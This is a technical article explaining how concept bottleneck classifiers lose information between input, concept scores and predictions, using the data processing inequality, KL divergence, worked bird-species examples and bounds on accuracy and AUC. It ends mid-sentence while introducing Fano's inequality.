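# Information loss through a concept layer: what the data processing inequality says about concept bottleneck models

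## How a concept bottleneck model passes information from input to label

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a set of human-readable properties, or concepts, from an input such as a photograph, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. From a picture of a bird, a CBM might compute scores for "curved beak", "red wing" and "striped chest", and then predict the species from the scores without using the picture again. The concept encoder, which maps the input to the scores, is usually a large neural network. The label classifier, which maps the scores to a species, is often just a weighted sum.

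Researchers had built systems of this kind for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea and gave it its present name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their method turns almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. If g is the concept encoder and f the label classifier, the prediction for an input x is f(g(x)).

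The field has since grown quickly. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images. The rest cover text, tables, video and time series; one typical text model classifies restaurant reviews using concepts such as "overpriced". Early CBMs needed people to label every concept by hand. In many recent ones, a language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, scores them. A few CBMs generate images instead of classifying them.

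Most papers test concept bottleneck models on CUB, a data set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues prepared a version that describes each bird by 112 yes-or-no attributes, covering features such as beak shape and wing colour. Two species are enough for the mathematics, so the example here uses Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, a pair that a recent user study took from CUB.

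### Annotated concepts, concept scores, labels and predictions

Besides the input X, a CBM involves four variables. The annotated concepts C are the concept labels supplied with the data, and the concept scores Ĉ are the model's predictions of those concepts. The true label Y is the bird's species, and Ŷ is the species that the label classifier predicts. For example, a photo may show a Savannah sparrow (Y) from behind. C may correctly list a striped chest, because the species has one. With no chest in view, the encoder may give "striped chest" a score of 0.3 in Ĉ, which is wrong for the species, and the label classifier may then incorrectly predict "Le Conte's" (Ŷ).

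The gap between C and Ĉ needs careful interpretation because C does not always describe the individual picture correctly. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-wide labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement is annotation error, since a single crowd worker annotated each picture. Much of it comes from body parts that are not visible in the photograph and from differences between males and females of a species. But the CBMs in the same audit matched the species-wide labels about 95% of the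 time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that an encoder can do this only by predicting what is typical of the species, including features that nobody could see in the photograph.

At test time, the model computes concept scores Ĉ from the input X, then predicts the label Ŷ from Ĉ. It does not use the true concepts C unless a person supplies a value. In a strict CBM, the prediction therefore depends on the input only through the concept scores by construction, however good or bad those scores are.

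A second condition, completeness, sounds similar to the first but is different. A concept set is complete if the annotated concepts C contain all the information the input X has about the label Y, so that anyone who knows C learns nothing more about Y from X. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) spelled out this assumption. Completeness depends on the birds and the annotations, so it can fail even when the network works exactly as designed. For example, if two species differ only in their feet and no concept covers feet, the set is incomplete. Knab and colleagues state the assumption using c for the model's own activations, which makes it easy to confuse the two conditions.

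### Soft scores, hard scores and three ways to train

For each concept, the encoder typically computes a logit, which can be any real number, and converts it into a probability. A logit of 2.6 for "striped chest" becomes a probability of 0.93. Both numbers are soft concept scores. A hard score is either 0 or 1, obtained by rounding 0.93 up to 1 or by drawing a 1 with probability 0.93. Havasi and colleagues give hard scores to the label classifier and average its output over many such draws. Most of the models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use soft scores. Rounding can lose information, because two photographs that score 0.93 and 0.71 both become 1, while a label classifier that receives the soft scores can treat them differently.

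Koh and colleagues set out three training schemes. Independent training fits the encoder to predict C from X and separately fits the label classifier to predict Y from C, so the label classifier meets the encoder's imperfect scores for the first time at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, and then fits the label classifier to the encoder's scores. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum,

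$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss},$$

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model turns into an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts at all; as λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. All three schemes produce the same architecture, but they put different things into Ĉ, and the accuracy of the final prediction differs as well. Knab and colleagues found no dominant scheme.

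### Why anyone accepts the restriction

Reducing a photograph to a short list of concept scores may handicap a capable network, but people hope it will give them predictions they can inspect and correct. A birdwatcher can look at the scores behind a wrong prediction, notice that "striped chest" is too low, set it to 1 and run the label classifier again. Replacing a score this way is called an intervention, and it suits tasks where the concepts are easier to judge than the label. For example, most people can name the colour of a bird's wing more easily than its species.

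Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the annotated values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They took the corrections from the data set, but a person using the model would first have to spot the mistake.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In their sparrow study, 342 participants had to tell two species apart, some with help from a CBM that used six concepts and was right on eight pictures out of ten. Participants without help got 73% right, those who saw only the model's answer 79%, those who also saw the concepts 82%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. Only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and neither did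 significantly better than the answer-only group. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raises that group's score to 86%, which is narrowly significant against the answer-only group (p = 0.049), but removing the least active people from only one group biases the comparison in its favor.

A parallel study with 363 people and phishing emails found no overall gain from showing people the model's concepts rather than only its answer. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts and could not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only its answer. The bottleneck therefore helps under some conditions but only slightly on average, so it is worth working out how much information it loses.

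### Measuring information about the label

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at the evidence:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

If both sparrows are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If nine birds in ten are Savannah sparrows, it is only 0.47 bits, because a guess is usually right. With 200 equally common species it is about 7.6 bits. (Natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

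Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty another variable removes:

$$I(Y;\hat C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat C),$$

where the last term is the average entropy of Y that remains once Ĉ is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept layer consists of one hard score for "striped chest", which equals 1 on 80% of Savannah photographs and on 10% of Le Conte's photographs. With equally common species, a score of 1 makes Savannah 89% likely and a score of 0 makes it 18% likely. On average 0.60 bits of uncertainty remain, so the score carries 0.40 bits about the species. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the equivalent form H(Y) + H(Ĉ) − H(Y, Ĉ), which makes it plain that the quantity is symmetric: the species tells as much about the score as the score does about the species.

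Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

For soft scores with densities, an integral replaces the sum. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced the measure for the statistical problem of telling populations apart, and that is its job here. Let P be the distribution of the stripe score among Savannah sparrows and Q its distribution among Le Conte's sparrows. A score of 1 is eight times as likely under P as under Q, which amounts to 3 bits of evidence for Savannah. A score of 0 is 4.5 times as likely under Q, or about 2.17 bits of evidence the other way. Averaged over Savannah photographs, the evidence comes to

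$$0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 2.17 \approx 1.97 \text{ bits}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal, in which case the score is useless for telling the species apart.

Applied to the concept layer of a two-class CBM, this quantity is the discriminability of the concept scores:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat c \mid y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat c \mid y=0)\big).$$

*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense for a CBM that classifies graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Replacing ĉ with ŷ in the same formula gives the discriminability of the final prediction.

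With several concepts, ĉ stands for the whole list of scores, and discriminability depends on their joint distribution. If six scores each have the stripe score's discriminability of 1.97 bits and are independent of one another within each species, their combined discriminability is 6 × 1.97, or about 11.8 bits. Six copies of the stripe score still have a combined discriminability of 1.97 bits. The number of concepts in a bottleneck is therefore a poor guide to how well it separates the classes.

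KL divergence is asymmetric, so one has to fix which class comes first. Swapping the two sparrows changes the stripe score's discriminability from 1.97 bits to 1.65. KL divergence can also be infinite. If the score never equals 1 on a Le Conte's sparrow, a score of 1 identifies the bird as a Savannah sparrow, and the discriminability is infinite because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. Classification is still imperfect, because the score is 0 on a fifth of the Savannah sparrows, which makes them look like Le Conte's. The mutual information in this case is only 0.61 bits out of a possible 1.

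Unlike discriminability, mutual information also depends on how common the classes are. If Savannah sparrows make up only a tenth of the photographs, the original stripe score carries 0.16 bits of mutual information instead of 0.40. Its discriminability stays at 1.97 because that measure depends only on how the score behaves within each species. Discriminability is the natural measure for a pair of classes, especially when one is rare. For all 200 species at once, mutual information is more convenient because discriminability would require comparing 39,800 ordered pairs.

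The label classifier receives only the concept scores. If it predicts "Savannah" whenever the stripe score is 1 and "Le Conte's" whenever it is 0, its prediction has the full 1.97 bits of discriminability. If it predicts the same species for every photograph, its prediction has none. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that even a larger or more sophisticated label classifier cannot exceed 1.97 bits. Real concept layers have dozens of correlated, real-valued scores, and real label classifiers fall somewhere between these two extremes. How much of the photograph's information about the species can the label classifier recover from the concept scores?

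## The data processing inequality for KL divergence, and when nothing is lost

At most, the label classifier can recover everything that the concept scores hold about the species. For two classes, the data processing inequality (DPI) expresses this limit as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y \mid y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat y \mid y=0)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat c \mid y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat c \mid y=0)\big).$$

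The left side is the discriminability of the prediction, and the right side is the discriminability of the concept scores. With 200 species, the inequality holds for every pair of species separately. A second version covers all the classes at once:

$$I(Y;\hat Y) \;\le\; I(Y;\hat C).$$

In both versions, ŷ can be any output of the label classifier, such as a species name, a probability or a logit.

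Both versions depend on one condition: given the concept scores, the label classifier must produce its prediction in the same way whatever the true class. In symbols,

$$p(\hat y \mid \hat c, y=1) = p(\hat y \mid \hat c, y=0).$$

Textbooks write this as the Markov chain Y → Ĉ → Ŷ. A strict CBM satisfies the condition by construction. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), ŷ = f(ĉ), so two photographs with identical scores get the same prediction even if one shows a Savannah sparrow and the other a Le Conte's. The label classifier may also use random numbers, as long as they are unrelated to the species. Training it on labelled examples doesn't break the condition, because its weights are the same for every photograph once training ends. The condition fails if the label classifier also sees part of the photograph, or if somebody who recognises the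 bird corrects the encoder's scores first. In either case, the prediction can separate the species better than the encoder's scores do.

### A proof that also gives the size of the loss

The proof works out one divergence in two ways. Treat the scores and the prediction as a pair (ĉ, ŷ). Within each class, the probability of a pair is the probability of the scores times the probability of the prediction given those scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence of the pair splits into two terms, a result known as the chain rule:

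$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pair}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat c \mid y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat c \mid y=0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat c \sim p(\hat c \mid y=1)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y \mid \hat c, y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat y \mid \hat c, y=0)\big)\Big].$$

The second term measures how differently the label classifier treats the two classes when the scores are the same. It is zero under the Markov condition, so anyone who already has the scores gains no further evidence about the species from the prediction.

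The chain rule works equally well in the other order, with the prediction first:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pair}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y \mid y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat y \mid y=0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p(\hat y \mid y=1)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat c \mid \hat y, y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat c \mid \hat y, y=0)\big)\Big].$$

Both right-hand sides equal the same number. If the divergences are finite, subtracting gives

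$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\hat c) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat y)}_{\text{loss}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p(\hat y \mid y=1)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat c \mid \hat y, y=1)\,\|\,p(\hat c \mid \hat y, y=0)\big)\Big],$$

where KL(ĉ) and KL(ŷ) are short for the two discriminabilities. The right side is an average of KL divergences, and a KL divergence is never negative. (Since ln t ≤ t − 1, the sum of P ln(Q/P) is at most the sum of Q − P over the outcomes that P allows, which is at most zero. That sum is −KL.) The loss is therefore zero or positive, which proves the inequality.

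The loss formula is more informative than the inequality. It measures how much someone who knows the prediction could still learn about the species from the scores. Suppose the model predicts "Savannah" for some photographs of Savannah sparrows and some of Le Conte's sparrows. If the scores tend to differ between the two species among these photographs, the prediction has left out useful information.

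Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, showed that the loss equals a conditional information, extending results that Kullback and Leibler had obtained in a narrower setting. Kullback (1973), in *Some Topics in Statistical Information Theory*, proved the same identity and the condition under which the loss is zero. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, applies the identity to algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with random rewards. The usual proofs for these algorithms use only the inequality and don't measure the loss.

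The mutual information version follows from the KL version. I(Y; Ĉ) is the average, over classes, of the KL divergence between that class's distribution of scores and the overall distribution of scores. The label classifier processes both distributions in the same way, so the KL inequality applies to each class, and averaging over classes gives I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; Ĉ). The loss is again a conditional quantity, I(Y; Ĉ | Ŷ), which is the information the scores provide about the species when the prediction is already known. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (Makur and Zheng, 2015) states the two inequalities side by side for a wider family of divergences. For both KL divergence and mutual information, equality holds exactly when the output is sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information about the label that its source contains.

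### Which outputs are sufficient

The loss is an average of terms that cannot be negative, so it is zero only if every term is zero. For each prediction that occurs in class 1, the scores behind it must have the same distribution in both classes. Suppose the label classifier is a fixed function, as it usually is. Then, for any scores ĉ that lead to the prediction ŷ,

$$p(\hat c \mid \hat y, y) = \frac{p(\hat c \mid y)}{p(\hat y \mid y)}.$$

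Setting this equal for the two classes and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p(\hat c \mid y=1)}{p(\hat c \mid y=0)} = \frac{p(\hat y \mid y=1)}{p(\hat y \mid y=0)}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the scores, which is how many times as probable they are in class 1 as in class 0. The right side depends only on the prediction, so nothing is lost if and only if the likelihood ratio is a function of the prediction. The label classifier can therefore merge different scores into one prediction without loss, provided they have the same likelihood ratio.

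An exercise from Kullback and Leibler's 1951 paper, which the blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014) works through, illustrates the rule. An observation falls into one of four categories. Under hypothesis A each category has probability 0.25, and under hypothesis B the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The likelihood ratios of B to A are 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Merging the last two categories loses no information because their ratios are equal. Reducing the four categories to two groups always loses some, and the amount depends on the grouping. Here the divergence is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Grouping the first two categories together and the last two together keeps 91% of it. Separating the first category from the other three keeps 60%. Pairing the first with the third, and the second with the fourth, keeps only 9%, because each group then mixes evidence for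 B with evidence for A.

For a CBM, the most useful sufficient output is a correct probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 given the scores are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the probability determines the ratio. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) proves more generally that the probability from an optimal classifier, though a single number, has the same divergence between the classes as all the features together.

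The probability need not be accurate. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows that a strictly monotonic function of the likelihood ratio preserves the ratio. An overconfident label classifier that reports 0.99 where the right answer is 0.8 loses no information if it distorts all its probabilities by the same rule and that rule preserves their order. The classifier must still rank every case as the true probability would, which is a demanding requirement. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) points out that this amounts to solving the whole problem of ranking positive cases above negative ones.

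A label classifier could swap the names of the two sparrows and get nearly every bird wrong without losing any discriminability. This is because discriminability measures what a reader could work out from the output, and a reader might notice the swap and undo it.

The equality test also needs finite divergences. Liese's *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* includes this restriction in the theorem. Suppose the stripe score is never 1 on a Le Conte's sparrow, so that the concept scores have infinite discriminability. A label classifier that reads only the stripe score and ignores an informative beak score also has infinite discriminability. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, even though the classifier has discarded the information in the beak score.

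### Two concepts and four label classifiers

Consider a concept layer with two hard scores. Each is 1 with probability 0.8 in class 1 and 0.2 in class 0, and the two are independent within each class. One score has a discriminability of

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.832 \text{ nats},$$

so the layer holds 1.664 nats, or 2.40 bits. If both scores are 1, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. If both are 0, it is 1/16. If they disagree, it is 1, because the two pieces of evidence cancel.

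Four simple outputs keep very different amounts of this. The table gives the discriminability in both directions and the mutual information for equally common classes, all in nats.

| Output | KL, class 1 from class 0 | KL, class 0 from class 1 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 1.664 | 1.664 | 0.319 |
| AND (1 if both are 1) | 1.421 | 0.831 | 0.230 |
| First score alone | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.193 |
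| XOR (1 if they differ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum merges only the two patterns in which the scores disagree, and those have the same likelihood ratio, so no information is lost. Balsubramani relies on the same kind of summary. For many common reward distributions, the number of tries and the total reward for each option keep all the evidence in an algorithm's history.

AND outputs 0 both when the scores disagree and when both are 0, so it merges those patterns. In class 1, the output is 0 in 36% of cases. Among those cases, the divergence between the two classes' score distributions is 0.673 nats, so the loss formula gives 0.36 × 0.673 = 0.242 nats. This matches the difference between 1.664 and 1.421, up to rounding. When the output is 1, both scores must be 1, so those cases add nothing to the loss.

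XOR gives the same output for the strongest evidence for class 1 and the strongest evidence against it. Its output is 1 on 32% of cases in each class, so it can't be used to tell the classes apart. How much information XOR loses depends on the data as well as on the function. If the classes differed only in how often the two concepts agreed, XOR would keep all the information that distinguishes them, while neither concept alone would keep any.

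The second column of the table shows that the comparison depends on the direction of the divergence. Measured from class 1, AND keeps far more than the first score alone, but measured from class 0 it keeps very slightly less. An AND of 1 is strong evidence for class 1, but it occurs in only 4% of class 0 cases, compared with 64% of class 1 cases, so averaging over class 0 gives that evidence little weight.

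These figures are mildly encouraging for the weighted sums that many CBMs use as label classifiers. If hard scores are independent within each class, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum of separate contributions from each concept, so a weighted sum with the right weights is sufficient for any number of concepts. Wrong weights can also be sufficient. For example, weights of 1 and 2 give each of the four patterns a different total, so no information is lost, although the totals rank two equally good pieces of evidence differently. The model does lose information if it reports only which side of a badly placed threshold such a total falls on.

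### Turning a real-valued score into a decision

Thresholding a score can lose much of its discriminability, even at the best threshold. Suppose the concept layer has one soft score s, normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean 2 for Savannah sparrows and 0 for Le Conte's. The log-likelihood ratio is 2s − 2. Its average over Savannah sparrows is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, so the score has a discriminability of 2 nats.

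Now let the label classifier answer "Savannah" if s is above the midpoint, 1, and "Le Conte's" otherwise. It is right on 84.1% of the birds of each species. The discriminability of the answer is

$$0.841\ln\frac{0.841}{0.159} + 0.159\ln\frac{0.159}{0.841} = 1.139 \text{ nats},$$

or 57% of what the score held. The missing 0.861 nats is the strength of the evidence. A score of 1.1 favours Savannah by only 0.2 nats and a score of 3 favours it by 4, but the answer is "Savannah" in both cases.

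Moving the threshold helps only modestly. In this direction, the best threshold is near 1.6 and keeps about 1.28 nats. If the model instead outputs a third answer, "unsure", whenever the score is between 0 and 2, its output keeps 1.475 nats. Reporting the probability of "Savannah" keeps all 2 nats.

The midpoint rule loses 43% of the divergence, but when the two species are equally common it makes as few errors as any rule that reads the score itself. Liese's paper shows that an output is sufficient if and only if it leaves the lowest achievable error rate unchanged for every possible class frequency. The yes/no answer leaves that rate unchanged at equal frequencies but raises it at some others. If one bird in ten is a Savannah sparrow, a person who sees the score can require stronger evidence before naming the rarer bird, and will be wrong 7.0% of the time. A person who sees only the yes/no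 answer can do no better than say "Le Conte's" every time and be wrong 10% of the time.

### From photograph to scores to prediction

The encoder is a processing step too. It computes the scores from the photograph without access to the species, so the same theorem covers it, and the two inequalities join up:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\hat c) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(x).$$

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the corresponding argument with mutual information, for a language model that maps an input to an output through an intermediate variable. It calls the information lost in the first step "encoder loss" and the information lost in the second "decoder loss". It also adds a "marginalization loss" before the input, for relevant facts that the input never contained, such as a sparrow's song when the input is a photograph of the bird.

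When the divergences are finite, the losses at the two stages add up to the total loss. Suppose the photographs in the last example had a discriminability of 5 nats. The encoder would then have lost 3 nats and the yes/no decision a further 0.861. Replacing the label classifier could recover at most the 0.861. Recovering any of the other 3 would require a different encoder, with the same concepts or new ones. The encoder's loss can also be divided by layer, since each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network computes its values from the layer before. Niu and colleagues apply the inequality to the last two steps of such a sequence, from a graph network's internal representation to its concept scores and then to its prediction.

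The annotated concepts C are not in this chain, so the inequality does not determine whether the scores separate the species better or worse than the annotations do.

### A ceiling and never a floor

A label classifier that answers "Savannah" for every photograph satisfies the inequality whether the scores contain 2 nats of information or 200. So the DPI alone doesn't guarantee a good prediction, however much information the concept layer contains.

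Researchers mostly use the theorem to prove that something is impossible. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, call it the "method of choice" for such proofs. They also list applications of its sharper versions, which quantify the loss when a step adds noise. Almost all are negative results, such as limits on what statisticians can learn from data under differential privacy, a formal protection for individuals' records. The exception is Boyen and Koller's work on tracking a hidden process over time with approximate probabilities. They needed to show that their approximation errors would not build up, and an upper limit on divergence helped because the divergence measured error. In a CBM, the divergence measures how well the output separates the classes, so an upper limit can only be a restriction.

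The inequality lets us infer a minimum discriminability for the earlier stages of the model from the discriminability of its prediction. If a yes/no prediction has a discriminability of 1.139 nats, the scores behind it must have at least that much, and so must the photographs. An informative concept layer does not by itself show that the prediction is good. To guarantee a minimum for the prediction, we also need an upper limit on the loss, which has to come from some further fact about the label classifier.

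## What a limit on divergence means for accuracy, AUC and log loss

The data processing inequality limits the discriminability of a prediction, but people usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, its AUC (how well it ranks cases) or its log loss (how good its probabilities are). The best achievable value of each also can't improve between the concept scores and the prediction, because anyone who has the scores can run the label classifier to get the prediction. It is harder to say how good those values can be for a given discriminability, such as 0.8 or 2 nats. Divergence gives only an upper limit on accuracy and AUC, often a loose one, but its relationship to log loss is exact. All divergences below are in nats.

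### Accuracy with two equally common classes

Let P be the distribution of the concept scores in class 1 and Q their distribution in class 0. A decision rule answers "class 1" whenever the scores fall in some set S, so it is right on a fraction P(S) of class 1 and 1 − Q(S) of class 0. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 P(S) + \tfrac12\big(1 - Q(S)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(S) - Q(S)\big).$$

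The largest possible value of P(S) − Q(S) is the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + TV/2, so an upper limit on TV also limits accuracy.

The best-known limit is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof that itself relies on the data processing inequality. Replace the scores with the yes/no answer to "are they in S?", which can't increase the divergence. Only two biased coins are left to compare, with probabilities p = P(S) and q = Q(S), and their divergence is

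$$\int_q^p \frac{p-x}{x(1-x)}\,dx \;\ge\; 4\int_q^p (p-x)\,dx = 2(p-q)^2,$$

because x(1 − x) is never more than ¼. Choosing the S with the largest gap gives the inequality.

Pinsker's limit reaches 1 at a divergence of 2 nats, and from there on it rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still works in that range:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Summing the smaller of P and Q over all outcomes gives 1 − TV, and summing the larger gives 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least (Σ√(PQ))², which is at least e^(−KL) by Jensen's inequality. So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker gives the tighter limit up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber does above that.

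A slightly looser version, TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL), leads to a formula that is easy to remember:

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \tfrac14 e^{-\mathrm{KL}}.$$

*When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) gives this limit with ½ in place of ¼. The ½ belongs to the limit on TV, and converting TV to accuracy halves it again. The mistake is easy to miss because the ½ version gives the right answer, 50%, when the divergence is zero. But either hard score from the two-concept example has a divergence of 0.832 nats. The ½ version then limits accuracy to 78%, yet using the score itself as the prediction is right 80% of the time. The error is in a side comment, and the paper's method for ranking embedders (networks that turn texts or molecules into lists of numbers) doesn't depend on it.

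None of these formulas is the tightest possible. Reid and Williamson published an explicit best-possible bound in 2009, settling a question Igor Vajda had posed some 40 years earlier. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) reaches the same limit by reducing the problem to two coins and solving a one-dimensional minimisation numerically. The table applies the bounds to three concept layers from the previous section.

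| Concept layer | KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Tightest possible | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard score (0.8 / 0.2) | 0.832 | 82.2% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Two such scores, independent | 1.664 | 95.6% | 95.0% | 90.7% | 80.0% |
| One normal score, means 2 apart | 2.000 | 100% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 84.1% |

The tightest limit is within a point of the true value for the single hard score, but about 10 points too high for the other two layers. No better formula can close that gap, because for each divergence some pair of distributions reaches the limit.

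TV is the same in both directions but KL isn't, so one can compute KL in both directions and use the smaller value. For the AND of the two hard scores, the divergence is 1.421 nats measured from class 1 but only 0.831 measured from class 0. The smaller value limits accuracy to 80.6%, and the true maximum is 80%.

### Why divergence and accuracy can part ways

In the two-concept example, the sum of the scores, their AND and the first score alone each allow exactly 80% accuracy. The first score alone has half the divergence of the pair, so a label classifier can lose half the divergence without losing any accuracy on average. When the classes are equally common, the second score never changes the best answer, because it either agrees with the first or leaves the two classes equally likely.

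The lost divergence matters at other class frequencies, as it did when a yes/no answer replaced the normal score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that a whole family of divergences, including KL, are weighted averages of one simple quantity: how much the scores reduce the lowest achievable error rate when class 1 makes up a fraction π of the cases. For KL measured from class 1, the weights work out to

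$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{reduction in error at } \pi}{\pi^2(1-\pi)}\,d\pi.$$

When the classes are equally common, accuracy depends on this reduction only at π = ½. The first score alone reduces errors only if class 1 makes up between 20% and 80% of cases. Using both scores widens that range to between about 6% and 94%.

Discriminability can also be large when accuracy is poor, even for an ideal label classifier. Suppose a hard score is 1 on 1% of class 1 and never on class 0. Its divergence measured from class 1 is infinite, because a score of 1 occurs only in class 1. But TV is only 0.01, so the best accuracy is 50.5%. Measuring from class 0 gives 0.01 nats, which limits accuracy to about 53.5%. Switching direction doesn't always help, though. If the score also takes a third value on 1% of class 0 and never on class 1, both divergences are infinite and the best accuracy is still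 50.5%.

### AUC depends on the shape of the scores

AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn class 1 case has a higher score than a randomly drawn case from the other class, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect ranking. Like KL, it doesn't depend on how common the classes are.

If the scores are normally distributed in each class with the same variance σ² and means δ apart, a single formula connects AUC to KL. The divergence is δ²/(2σ²). The difference between two independent scores, one from each class, is normal with mean δ and variance 2σ², and AUC is the probability that this difference is positive. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

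$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}\big).$$

Niu and colleagues use this relation to turn a claim about divergence into a claim about AUC. For the normal score in the table, the relation gives an AUC of Φ(√2), or 92.1%.

The formula can be far off for distributions with other shapes. Suppose a score is normal with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 3 in class 1 and 1 in class 0. The divergence is 2.90 nats, so the formula predicts an AUC of 95.6%. The actual AUC is 50%, because a class 1 score is as likely to fall below a class 0 score as above it. Even ranking cases by the score's distance from zero, which uses the evidence properly, raises the AUC only to 79.5%.

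The reason is easiest to see on the ROC curve, which plots the share of class 1 that a score catches against the share of class 0 that it wrongly flags as the threshold falls. AUC is the area under this curve. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that KL depends on the curve's slope. When cases are ranked by likelihood ratio, the slope at each point equals that ratio. A short, very steep stretch at the start of the curve can therefore add a great deal of divergence and hardly any area. In the extreme case, the score that is 1 on 1% of class 1 has infinite KL and an AUC of 50.5%.

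An upper limit that holds for every shape does exist. Khajavi and Kuh (2016), in *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds*, find the ROC curve with the largest area for a given divergence, and derive the simpler bound

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}-1}.$$

At a divergence of 2 nats, this bound allows an AUC of up to 95.0%, compared with 92.1% in the equal-variance normal case. At 0.832 nats, it allows up to 84.0%, while the single hard score has an AUC of 80%.

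Some information losses lower AUC without lowering accuracy. The sum of the two hard scores has an AUC of 89.6%, while AND and the first score alone have 80% each. All three have a TV of 0.6, so TV doesn't determine AUC either. For a score that ranks cases by likelihood ratio, TV only confines AUC to a range, from ½ + TV/2 to ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 80% to 92% here. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the upper end of that range as the exact AUC of the best possible detector, but it is only an upper bound, as the first score's AUC of 80% shows.

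### Fano's inequality for 200 species

For many classes at once, Fano's inequality says how much mutual information a given accuracy requires. Suppose a model chooses among M species and is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows its prediction could find the true species by asking two questions. The answer to "was the model right?" is worth at most

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

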